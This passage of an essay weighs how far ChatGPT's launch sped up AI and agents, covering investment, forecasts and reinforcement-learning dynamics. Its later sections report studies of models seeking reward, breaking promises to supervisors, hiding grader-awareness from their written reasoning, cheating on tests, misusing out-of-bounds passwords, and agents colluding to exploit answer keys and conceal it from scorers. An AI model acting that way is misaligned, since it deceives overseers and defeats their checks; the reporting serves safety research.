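The truth is probably in between. Google and OpenAI already had the money and staff to train large models in the winter of 2022–23, and neither was waiting for the public to notice. But data centers take a long time to build, so deciding to build one earlier may well have saved most of the fifteen weeks. The gain could also have been more than fifteen weeks, because GPT-4 might have impressed fewer people if it had first come out as a tool for paying developers, and interest in AI would then have taken longer to grow.

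Christiano's reasoning assumes that a similar shock was on its way. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that OpenAI's rivals would have started catching up whenever somebody released an equivalent AI. The AI company Conjecture criticizes this kind of argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, quoting Christiano's post as an example. Conjecture argues that doing work which others would soon have done causes much more harm than it may appear to, and that a merely plausible case for advancing AI's capabilities isn't good enough. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats "soon" as "immediately", but it doesn't much affect the estimates above, because they already attribute to ChatGPT the weeks before a similar shock would have come.

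### RLHF or the chat box?

Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about why ChatGPT succeeded. If RLHF made the product possible, safety researchers are partly responsible for whatever the launch caused.

Habryka thought RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and gave it at least half the credit. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. He had seen comparisons of two models that OpenAI offered to developers in 2022, one trained to imitate good answers and the other also trained with RLHF, and the differences were real but modest. He thought ChatGPT became popular because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to use, and because few people knew how good language models had become. He expected a version trained only on good examples of dialogue would have done about as well.

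The chat interface can't be the whole explanation, though, because Meta's BlenderBot was also a public chatbot and caused no such excitement. One participant in the discussion had repeatedly tested the earlier of OpenAI's two models in conversation and found it unimpressive, but noticed on the day ChatGPT was released that the new system was clearly better. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't show which change in training was responsible.

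Another reply to Christiano was that he was comparing the wrong thing. RLHF may improve a model's good answers only slightly while preventing many more of its terrible ones, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries mostly about the terrible ones. The physicist Michael Nielsen made this point in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), where he called practical alignment work extremely accelerationist because it makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. He thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016, newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions.

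Microsoft's new Bing chatbot is a poor test of whether chatbots need RLHF to be viable products. In February 2023 it insulted and threatened some of its users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the technique made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. But Bing's chatbot could also search the web, and some users planted pages there to steer it. Another participant blamed bad training data, because the chatbot repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not.

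ChatGPT probably reached so many people because its interface was easy to use, and OpenAI could keep it open to them because of its RLHF training. Galactica's quick withdrawal suggests that OpenAI needed some way to make the model behave. RLHF was the method it had, though cruder ones might have been enough.

Even if ChatGPT depended on RLHF, OpenAI's work on RLHF sped up AI by at most the time others would have taken to develop it. DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, described a chatbot trained with RLHF, called Sparrow, in September 2022. Habryka had argued that only OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, had their own versions. However, one of Sparrow's senior authors, Geoffrey Irving, had earlier started OpenAI's work on training language models with RLHF, which weakens the evidence that DeepMind developed it independently.

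Christiano was "pretty skeptical" that nobody else would have done it. He said John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have made something equally good. His "wild guess" was that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

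### Where the money went

The investment figures for 2023 don't look like the start of a boom. The second column below shows the total of acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding and share offerings from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of AI statistics. The third shows the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, most of which now goes to data centers.

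| Year | Corporate investment in AI | Capital spending by the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $361 billion | about $130 billion |
| 2022 | $253 billion | about $150 billion |
| 2023 | $201 billion | about $150 billion |
| 2024 | $253 billion | $251 billion |
| 2025 | $582 billion | $416 billion |

Corporate investment in AI fell by about a fifth in the year after ChatGPT's launch. About three-quarters of the fall was in mergers and acquisitions, which change who owns an AI company but don't necessarily fund research. Private funding fell by only 8%. High interest rates were hurting start-ups of every kind that year, so private funding might have fallen further without ChatGPT.

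According to the 2024 edition of the same index, private funding for generative AI was $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022. That increase of about $22 billion is more than twice Habryka's figure. But private funding for AI as a whole fell by about $9 billion, so much of the new money for generative AI may have been moved from other kinds of AI. For someone worried about AGI, a dollar moved from factory-inspection software to a large language model could matter as much as a new dollar.

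These figures measure investment deals, so they also miss most of what Google did, such as moving its own staff onto chatbots after the code red.

Capital spending is a better guide to how much computing power companies were building. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* and include equipment acquired on finance leases. The figures for earlier years are rounded from the companies' cash-flow statements and exclude these leases, so the table exaggerates the jump in 2024. Cash spending alone still rose about 55% that year.

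Spending therefore broke from its earlier path, but about a year after ChatGPT. The total was flat in 2023 because a drop of about $11 billion at Amazon, which was building fewer warehouses after the pandemic, offset increases elsewhere, mostly at Microsoft. One would expect a delay if ChatGPT prompted companies to plan data centers that they then had to design, equip and connect to the grid.

GPT-4 would have produced almost the same delay. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found that capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle had grown by 70% a year since that release, to nearly $500 billion in 2025. Annual totals can't separate the effects of two launches 104 days apart, and Epoch chose GPT-4 as its starting point without claiming that it caused the growth. If the trend continued, the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026, and in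 June Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that spending was on track. In October, plans listed by Fortune came to as much as $740 billion for the four companies without Oracle.

Estimates of how far ChatGPT brought AI spending forward depend on how much of the boom it caused. The four companies' spending grew by a little under 20% between 2021 and 2022. By a rough calculation, if it had kept growing at 20% a year, it would have reached its 2025 level in 2027 or 2028, two to three years later than it did. ChatGPT brought this level of spending forward by that much if it caused the whole boom, but by only 15 weeks if GPT-4 would have set off the same boom 15 weeks later.

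The second view seems much closer to the truth. Companies kept raising their spending in 2025 and 2026 because models kept improving and customers kept paying for them, and ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 explains little of either. Much of the new equipment also serves those customers. Epoch reported in June 2026 that demand for the text and code that models generate appeared to be growing much faster than the computing power available to produce it.

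### Training runs

If ChatGPT had made the field move much faster, the computing power that developers used to train their largest models might have started growing faster too. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla and colleagues found that the computing power used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since around 2010, or quadrupled each year. In 2024 Epoch, which Sevilla directs, updated the analysis with models released up to that May and put growth at four to five times a year. There was no obvious jump after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

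GPT-4 was the first major advance the public saw after ChatGPT, but it wasn't a response to ChatGPT, because OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Rivals needed time to assemble the chips for models of that size, so an analysis that ends in May 2024 might miss some of the later response.

The bigger difficulty is that Christiano and Habryka were arguing about shifts too small to show up in the compute trend. When training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, being four weeks ahead of schedule means using about 12% more compute, and being 16 weeks ahead means using about 59% more. Outsiders' estimates of a single model's compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two, because companies keep the details secret. The steady trend is evidence against the idea that ChatGPT brought large training runs forward by a year or more, but it is compatible with both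 men's estimates.

### Studies that use the launch as an event

Economists have used ChatGPT's launch date to measure other effects. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, in *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), ranked American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. In the two weeks after the launch, shares in the most exposed companies gained about 0.4% more per day than shares in the least exposed. Hui, Reshef and Zhou compared freelancers on Upwork and found that those in exposed occupations, such as writing, won fewer jobs and earned about 5% less per month after ChatGPT launched.

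These studies work because some companies and freelancers were much less exposed than others, which lets economists estimate what would have happened without the launch. AI research has no such comparison group. Every major lab heard about ChatGPT in the same week, and they all compete for the same chips and people. Share prices also moved within days, whereas a research program takes years to show results, and by then GPT-4 and many other releases have had their own effects.

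The stock-market study supports one link in the racing argument. Investors learned from ChatGPT about the value of using AI, even though developers had been able to use similar models for months. But the study doesn't measure how fast anyone was improving AI.

### Forecasts moved by years

Expert forecasts changed far more than either man's estimate. AI Impacts, a research group, asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the summer of 2022, and by 2047 in the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

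A forecast can change without the event itself moving, so the 13-year shift doesn't show that ChatGPT sped up AI by 13 years. Many researchers learned from ChatGPT how capable language models already were, and they moved their forecasts earlier to correct an old mistake. Habryka's highest estimate of the speed-up, 16 weeks, is about 2% of those 13 years.

The survey dates also vary with the wording of the question. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. That was 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey but 69 years later than the 2023 date for tasks, though the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. The samples also differed between years. The 2023 survey drew on a wider range of conferences and journals and had 2,778 respondents, up from 738.

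Other forecasters shortened their timelines later, for other reasons. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published a "Q3.5 Timelines Update" in which all its authors expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress substantially. Before that, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one of the leading labs. This is evidence about how fast the field was moving in 2026, but attributing any of that speed to ChatGPT would require knowing how far along that lab would have been if ChatGPT had launched 15 weeks later.

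A forecast that didn't change after ChatGPT's launch proves just as little. A researcher who expected in 2021 that some chatbot would soon become a sensation, and that investment would surge afterwards, had no reason to change her dates when it happened. Even if the launch brought AGI forward by months compared with a world in which nobody released a chatbot, her forecast would already have included that effect.

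## Did the push speed up agentic systems as well?

Christiano and Habryka's guesses about how much ChatGPT sped up AGI ranged from one week to sixteen. For anyone who wanted a safer kind of AI to come first, it also matters which kind ChatGPT sped up. If it had sped up text predictors but not agents, it would have lengthened the period in which only text predictors, the safer kind, existed. But companies built their agents out of text predictors, so most of what helped text predictors probably helped agents too.

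### How a text predictor becomes an agent

The loop that turns a language model into an agent needs only a short program. For the traveller's refund, it might work like this:

1. The program gives the model a goal (get the money back for the cancelled flight) and a list of commands, such as "search the web" and "send an email". It then asks for the next action.
2. The model predicts what a competent person would write at that point, perhaps a command to look up the airline's refund rules.
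3. The program carries out the command.
4. The program adds the result to the text it has already given the model and asks for the next action.
5. This repeats until the model writes that the job is finished or the program reaches a limit on time or money.

Anyone with access to a good enough model can write a program that turns it into an agent, so a developer can't ensure that its model remains a tool just by declining to build an agent itself.

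Getting the agent to work reliably is harder. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step it will finish 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it will finish 98% of the time. A modest improvement in prediction can therefore turn a useless agent into a useful one, even if the people who made the improvement had no interest in agents.

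### The pressure to remove the human

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AGI could work like Google Maps, which ranks the possible routes and leaves the driver to choose. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people won't be content with such tools for long, for both economic and technical reasons.

The economic reason is that checking takes time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time an automated trading system needs to make a decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the system's speed. As the machine gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay. Eventually the person may also make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the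 wrong square.

Gwern argues on technical grounds that agents will also be better at answering questions. A tool has to answer from whatever it is given, while an agent can choose what to read, how long to work and which experiment to run. An agent asked whether an airline owes a traveller a refund could find out why the airline cancelled the flight. An agent can also answer directly when acting wouldn't help, so with enough training to recognise those cases, it should never do worse than a tool.

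One reply is that systems get most of their intelligence from predicting fixed text, and that reinforcement learning adds specialised skills. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how models learn to reason, gives this some support. It found that reinforcement learning works partly by selecting among strategies that were already in the model's original training data, and that improving those strategies can matter less than choosing the right one for each problem. But this would make a good predictor the most valuable part of an agent, which should not reassure anyone hoping to keep predictors and agents separate.

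Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents. A company that would have to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to keep a person in charge. The pressure to adopt agents is strongest where speed matters and mistakes do little damage, or where somebody else pays for the mistakes.

### Planning ability in reserve

In 2024, some people who were worried about AI risk saw another way non-agentic AI could make later agents more dangerous. They had once expected the first agents to be poor planners, which would give people time to watch agents misbehave while they were still easy to stop. If non-agentic models become excellent at planning and forecasting first, that period may never come, because the first system with a goal of its own could get a plan from one of those models. The models' planning ability would then be an overhang, a capability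 that does little harm until an agent can use it.

The argument is also a reason to doubt some safety research. Suppose researchers learn to reduce a model's errors, and its plans improve from slightly worse than a person's to about as good. An agent that couldn't plan before gains a lot from this, while people gain little because they could already plan that well. Safety research avoids this problem if it applies directly to agents, for example by helping people understand what an agent is trying to do.

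The argument implies that if agents are coming anyway, it would be better to build them early, while the planners they can consult are still weak, than to build tools first. Both strategies depend on being able to speed up one kind of AI while holding back the other. That was hard after 2022, because the planner and the agent were usually the same model.

### From AutoGPT to personal agents

Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes two of the first attempts at agentic systems, BabyAGI and AutoGPT, which became popular in April 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4's release. Both gave GPT-4 a goal, had it write a to-do list and prompted it to work through the items one at a time. GPT-4 usually wrote a sensible list but lost track while following it. It would leave a small early mistake uncorrected and then get confused in everything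 that followed. One reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept rewriting its first task instead of moving on to the second. Most people had given up on both projects by the end of the year.

The main change in 2024 was in the models. StackBlitz, a company that makes programming tools, tried early that year to build a product that would write whole applications, but the models made too many errors in the code. It tried again with new models released in the middle of the year, and the product, Bolt.new, worked. Understanding AI links the improvement to a shift in training. Before 2024, the leading companies spent most of their computing power teaching models to predict text. They then began to put much more into reinforcement learning.

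Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains the main method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer sets a task whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem or code that must pass certain tests. The model attempts the task hundreds of times, and training reinforces every step of the attempts that end in the right answer. Because the program checks only the answer, training reinforces an attempt that got there by cheating as much as an honest one.

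This training produced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, and Anthropic's chief executive moved researchers onto similar models after seeing OpenAI's early success. By mid-2025, programmers could hand substantial tasks to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and other agents could operate a computer with a virtual mouse and keyboard. In December 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, in competition with Meta's Muse. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, so the traveller could now leave the whole refund to one of them.

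ChatGPT probably did little to make AutoGPT arrive sooner, because AutoGPT needed GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's move to reasoning models did follow a rival's progress, but that progress was in reinforcement learning, the method that people who favored text predictors wanted to avoid. The move shows that rivals copy a successful route to agents, but not that a better text predictor would have led them to it.

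ChatGPT more likely sped up agents by bringing in money. Training agents takes a great deal of computing power, and chatbots gave companies customers and investors to pay for it. If the launch brought the general build-up forward by some number of weeks, it probably brought agents forward by most of that time too.

The overall success of text prediction may have mattered far more than one launch. Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", because a system that begins with random actions seldom does anything worth rewarding. A language model can already write something close to a refund claim, so its attempts succeed often enough for training to improve them. Without language models, agents that can do general office work might have taken years longer. Nobody spent comparable sums on the alternatives, partly because of the boom in language models,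 so the length of the delay is unknown.

### What rewards did to the models

The case for text predictors depended on how they learn, and reinforcement learning brings back the danger that a model will learn to lie, as in the example of the invented hospital stay. Suppose a model lies in 20% of its attempts to get a refund, and its attempts succeed 60% of the time with a lie and 40% without one. If training makes each type of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the share with lies rises to 27% after one round, 65% after five and 94% after ten.

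Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that such changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form:

Change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

The covariance measures how strongly the trait and the reward go together. In the first round of the example it is 0.032 and the average reward is 0.44, so the share of attempts with lies rises by 0.032/0.44, or about 7 percentage points. A trait can spread without causing the reward. If the lies achieved nothing but happened to appear in the more persistent letters, they would spread along with the persistence. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning, their estimates closely tracked changes in the models' traits.

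A more worrying trait is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what its grader rewards and does that. (The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.) Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that serves its developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

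The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of o3 from a single training run, and recorded how often each copy broke the promise:

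| Version of o3 | Documents implied the grader rewards finishing | Documents implied the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents changed how the late version behaved when it believed the grader valued honesty, so that its honesty came to depend on what it expected the grader to reward. They didn't make it dishonest, since it had broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any of them.

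Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preference during training. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, its choices changed comparatively little, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to whatever it had read. However, the trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and the versions they studied had no safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released.

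The effect also doesn't appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was one person's project for a training course, so it carries less weight than the original study, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking and that the details of the training matter.

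One of those details may be variety. *Physics of RL*, a forum post that presents a simple mathematical model, assumes that in each attempt a model either thinks about its grader or doesn't. If q is the probability that it does:

Expected reward = q × (reward when it thinks about the grader) + (1 − q) × (reward when it doesn't)

Training raises q if thinking about the grader leads to higher reward. Training also improves the model's ordinary skills, which can remove that advantage before the habit spreads. But skill at fixing code may not help much with booking flights, whereas asking what the grader will reward could help with both. The more kinds of task the training includes, the more likely the habit is to spread, even if it starts out very rare. This follows only if the habit leads to higher reward on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post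 warns against taking the details too seriously.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, develops a more general method called Trait Selection Decomposition. The method measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it against real training runs. It too predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If so, the problem will be hard to avoid, because a company that wants an agent to do many kinds of work has to train it on that whole range.

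### How much of the safety advantage is left?

Christiano preferred language-model agents partly because people could read their intermediate steps. People often still can, as in the promise-breaking test, where o3's written reasoning frequently made its choice explicit. But in other tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of cases and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed some of those actions.

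Newer models can also keep such reasoning out of the text. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* compares written reasoning to a student's scrap paper and reports that models can choose what they write there when they suspect someone is watching. In November 2026 the start-up Goodfire published a method that uses signals inside a model to reward it for solving a problem in the right way, but had tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

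Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more encouraging experiment on how far bad habits spread. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated freely on anything that looked like a graded test, but elsewhere it was no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it. However, it would do such things if the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

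This suggests that a language model can keep its ordinary good behavior through a lot of bad reinforcement learning, but only in situations that don't resemble the training. An agent's daily work may closely resemble the training, since a customer who asks for a refund or a working program is also setting a task with a checkable result.

Developers have also made their agents cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a December 2026 benchmark from the security start-up Gray Swan, which recorded how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. Models from several other companies had rates of 10% or more. All these systems are language models, so the spread suggests that an agent's safety depends at least as much on how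 its developer trains it as on its paradigm.

Even at the low rates, an agent with many opportunities to cheat has a considerable chance of doing so at least once. With 20 independent opportunities a day, the daily chance would be 15% at a rate of 0.8% and 57% at a rate of 4.1%.

Anthropic's own test, Siren, showed a similar improvement. It gave agents tasks they couldn't always complete with the materials provided, and left useful files and passwords just outside the area where they had permission to work. The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused them in 25.8% of scenarios, while newer models did so in 0.6–1.6%. With clear rules and a way to report security weaknesses, five of the six models never misused the files or passwords. However, two of the models completed about 9% fewer tasks with these precautions, so a company that fears losing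 customers to a less careful rival may be reluctant to adopt them.

Tests like these become less reliable as reward-seeking grows, because a model that wants a good score will behave well when it recognises a safety test. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen when they told models what a grader wanted. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. A falling rate of cheating could therefore mean that models have become more honest, better at spotting tests, or both.

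### A better kind of agent?

A defender of acceleration can concede all this and still say the push did some good. If somebody was going to build agents anyway, the world may be better off with agents that grew out of language models than with agents that learned everything from rewards. The agent in the coin experiment had only its reward to guide it, and when it learned the wrong goal, nobody could explain the mistake to it. People can give a language-model agent rules in plain English, and Siren suggests that this helps. Hacker Opus also had something besides reward to guide it when nobody was grading it.

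However, the language that helps people supervise agents also helps agents coordinate. Hindustan Times reports that in June 2026 about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations began working together without being instructed to. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days and worked out how the system generated the answers to their tasks. They then spent days trying to hide this because they were concerned that a human scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. An agent trained from scratch in a video game would not have had this concern, because it would know nothing about human scorers.

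The defence also compares agents of equal ability, but the two kinds probably wouldn't have arrived at the same time. If agents trained from scratch would have taken another ten years, the world got a safer design but lost those years of preparation. No one has built a from-scratch agent that can do the same range of work, so the size of the safety difference is a matter of judgment. Language-model agents are probably safer at a given level of ability, mainly because people can instruct them and at least partly follow their reasoning. But the gap has probably narrowed since 2023, as developers have used more reinforcement learning.

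### The break-even example with agents included

In the earlier invented example, a push that raised the safer kind's chance of coming first from 0.3 to 0.5 was worthwhile as long as the lost time raised both risks by less than about 13%. Those risks were 10% if the safer kind came first and 20% if the agentic kind did. Suppose that turning the safer kind into agents raises its risk to 15%:

Before the push: 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 20% = 18.5%

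After the push: 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 20% = 17.5%

The push now lowers the total by only one percentage point, and the break-even increase falls to about 6% (18.5/17.5). The table shows how this changes with the risk after conversion. The last two columns show how much sooner AGI could arrive before the push did net harm, if each lost year raised the risks by 5% or 20% of their previous value.

| Safer kind's risk after conversion | Total risk before and after | Break-even increase | Limit at 5% a year | Limit at 20% a year |
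|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (conversion adds nothing) | 17% to 15% | 13% | 31 months | 8 months |
| 12% | 17.6% to 16% | 10% | 23 months | 6 months |
| 15% | 18.5% to 17.5% | 6% | 14 months | 4 months |
| 18% | 19.4% to 19% | 2% | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| 20% (no advantage left) | 20% to 20% | 0% | none | none |

If language-model agents are a better kind of agent, the figure after conversion stays below 20% and a push can still be worth some lost time. In the 15% row, at 20% a year, the limit is about 16 weeks, which happens to match Habryka's highest estimate of how far ChatGPT brought AGI forward. At 5% a year, the limit would be well above that estimate.

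An overhang in planning ability would reduce that room further, because it also makes agentic AI more dangerous. If better planners raised the risk from agentic AI from 20% to 22%, the total risk after the push would be 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 22%, or 18.5%, the same as before the push. There would then be no benefit to offset any lost time.

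## Does moving early make later progress slower and safer?

The break-even calculation assumes that every month lost to an early push is lost permanently. Some defenders of moving early disagree, arguing that fast progress now leaves less room for fast progress later and that people prepare better once they have real systems to study. If they are right, an early push could bring AGI forward and still leave the world better prepared for it.

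### OpenAI's case for releasing early

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues for a gradual transition to AGI rather than a sudden one. OpenAI expected that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems would give people and governments time to see what AI can do, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes were fairly low. It would also teach developers things they couldn't work out in advance. OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It also acknowledged that releases might one day do more harm than good, for example by accelerating an unsafe race. OpenAI had consulted forecasters about that risk before releasing GPT-4.

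Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that this reasoning assumes AI improves in small steps, so developers can use each system to prepare for the next. OpenAI had come to hold this view. If AGI will instead arrive in a single leap, developers can learn little about it from today's systems and can only practise by treating weak models with exaggerated caution. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, which it initially withheld. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

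These documents mostly claim that society adapts to gradual change and that developers learn from real use. Neither effect slows later progress. To conclude that moving early does, one must also claim that early progress uses up an overhang of unused computing power. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post, defends this claim, arguing that the overhang is probably small now compared with what it could become. Better chips, a sudden inflow of capital or a moratorium on large training runs could all enlarge it, and whoever then found the right methods could scale them up very abruptly.

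The claims also support different actions. Releasing a finished model can help society adapt, but only advancing the technology uses up an overhang. So a good argument for launching ChatGPT in November 2022 does not necessarily justify training its successor faster.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim about learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction from AI, replied to OpenAI's 2025 document in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. It argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that, because nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. Fortune (2025) reported a more practical complaint from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, that the 2025 document inclines the company to release a model unless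 somebody has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

MIRI's objection is strongest for the most capable systems. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the damage is limited and its developer learns something. The two sides disagree about whether such lessons carry over to a system that could escape human control.

### Half a day back

Christiano put numbers on the overhang argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better language-model agents would make later progress slower by about half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day of preparation while AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023. If c is the clawback, then:

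Net value of a day gained now = −1 + 2c

The −1 is the day of preparation lost now, and 2c is the value of the time returned later. The two cancel at c = 0.5, and the result runs from −1 to +0.8 over his whole range of c. AGI arrives sooner in every case, by half a day if c is 0.5. A positive result therefore means that people have less time in total, but the time returned later is worth more than the day they lost.

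He valued later time more highly because researchers would be able to study failures in systems much like the dangerous ones, and many more people would be working on the problem. Governments also seemed to respond mainly to what AI could already do. For policy work, he thought one day in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. The table shows how much depends on this second guess.

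| Value of a later day | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a day now | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Twice a day now | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Four times a day now | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2.6 |

Christiano's central guesses imply a net effect of exactly zero, so a small change in either one would make acceleration helpful or harmful. He was mildly optimistic about agents because he believed they were a safer design, a factor not included in this calculation.

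### Why some head starts fade

The earlier example of a one-year rise in spending shows where the returned time could come from. The extra money paid for 18 days of research, which a field that had grown 7.6-fold could do in about two and a half. In general, if the push doesn't change the size of the field:

c = 1 − (size of the field now ÷ size of the field when AGI arrives)

That example has a clawback of 0.87. A field that only doubled in size would give Christiano's 0.5, and tenfold growth would give 0.9.

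In 2023, agents were a promising case for moving early because companies spent very little on them and could spend many times more once agents became profitable.

This can't be true of every kind of progress. If chips, methods, trained staff and customers all reached today's level one day early, the world would be one day ahead of schedule and AGI would arrive exactly one day sooner, with no later slowdown to offset the gain. Clawback therefore averages zero across everything that drives AI, so if it is positive for some inputs, it must be negative for others.

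Christiano thought software had a positive clawback and that increasing the quantity and quality of computing power had a clawback well below zero. Chip-making already receives enormous investment, so others can't easily close a lead in it later, and a new factory keeps producing chips every year until AGI arrives. If software and hardware each supplied half of all progress and software had a clawback of 0.4, hardware's would have to be −0.4. A day gained through hardware would then bring AGI forward by 1.4 days, with a net value of −1.8.

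If AI companies bought every available chip today, they could train bigger models next year, but the next increase would have to wait for TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make more chips, and the one after that would have to wait for new factories. Christiano expected these waits to slow later progress, but they do so only if the early buying doesn't also lead manufacturers to build the factories sooner.

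ChatGPT's launch drew money into chips, staff and research all at once. This resembles moving the whole field forward, so the launch's clawback should be close to the average of zero. Christiano's more favorable figure applies to work on a neglected kind of software that attracts little attention.

He also thought acceleration had once been a better idea. He believed that training GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with a larger research community and many more of that era's weaker computers, would have reduced risk, because each further step would have been prohibitively expensive and easier to regulate. By 2023 he considered acceleration harmful on balance, because society was putting much more effort into adapting and developers were already on course to scale up by another factor of 100,000 distressingly fast.

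### Momentum

In 2023, Christiano responded to the obvious objection that faster progress early on leads to faster progress later. He argued that both theory and the previous ten years of AI supported the opposite view, though he admitted that the question wasn't straightforward.

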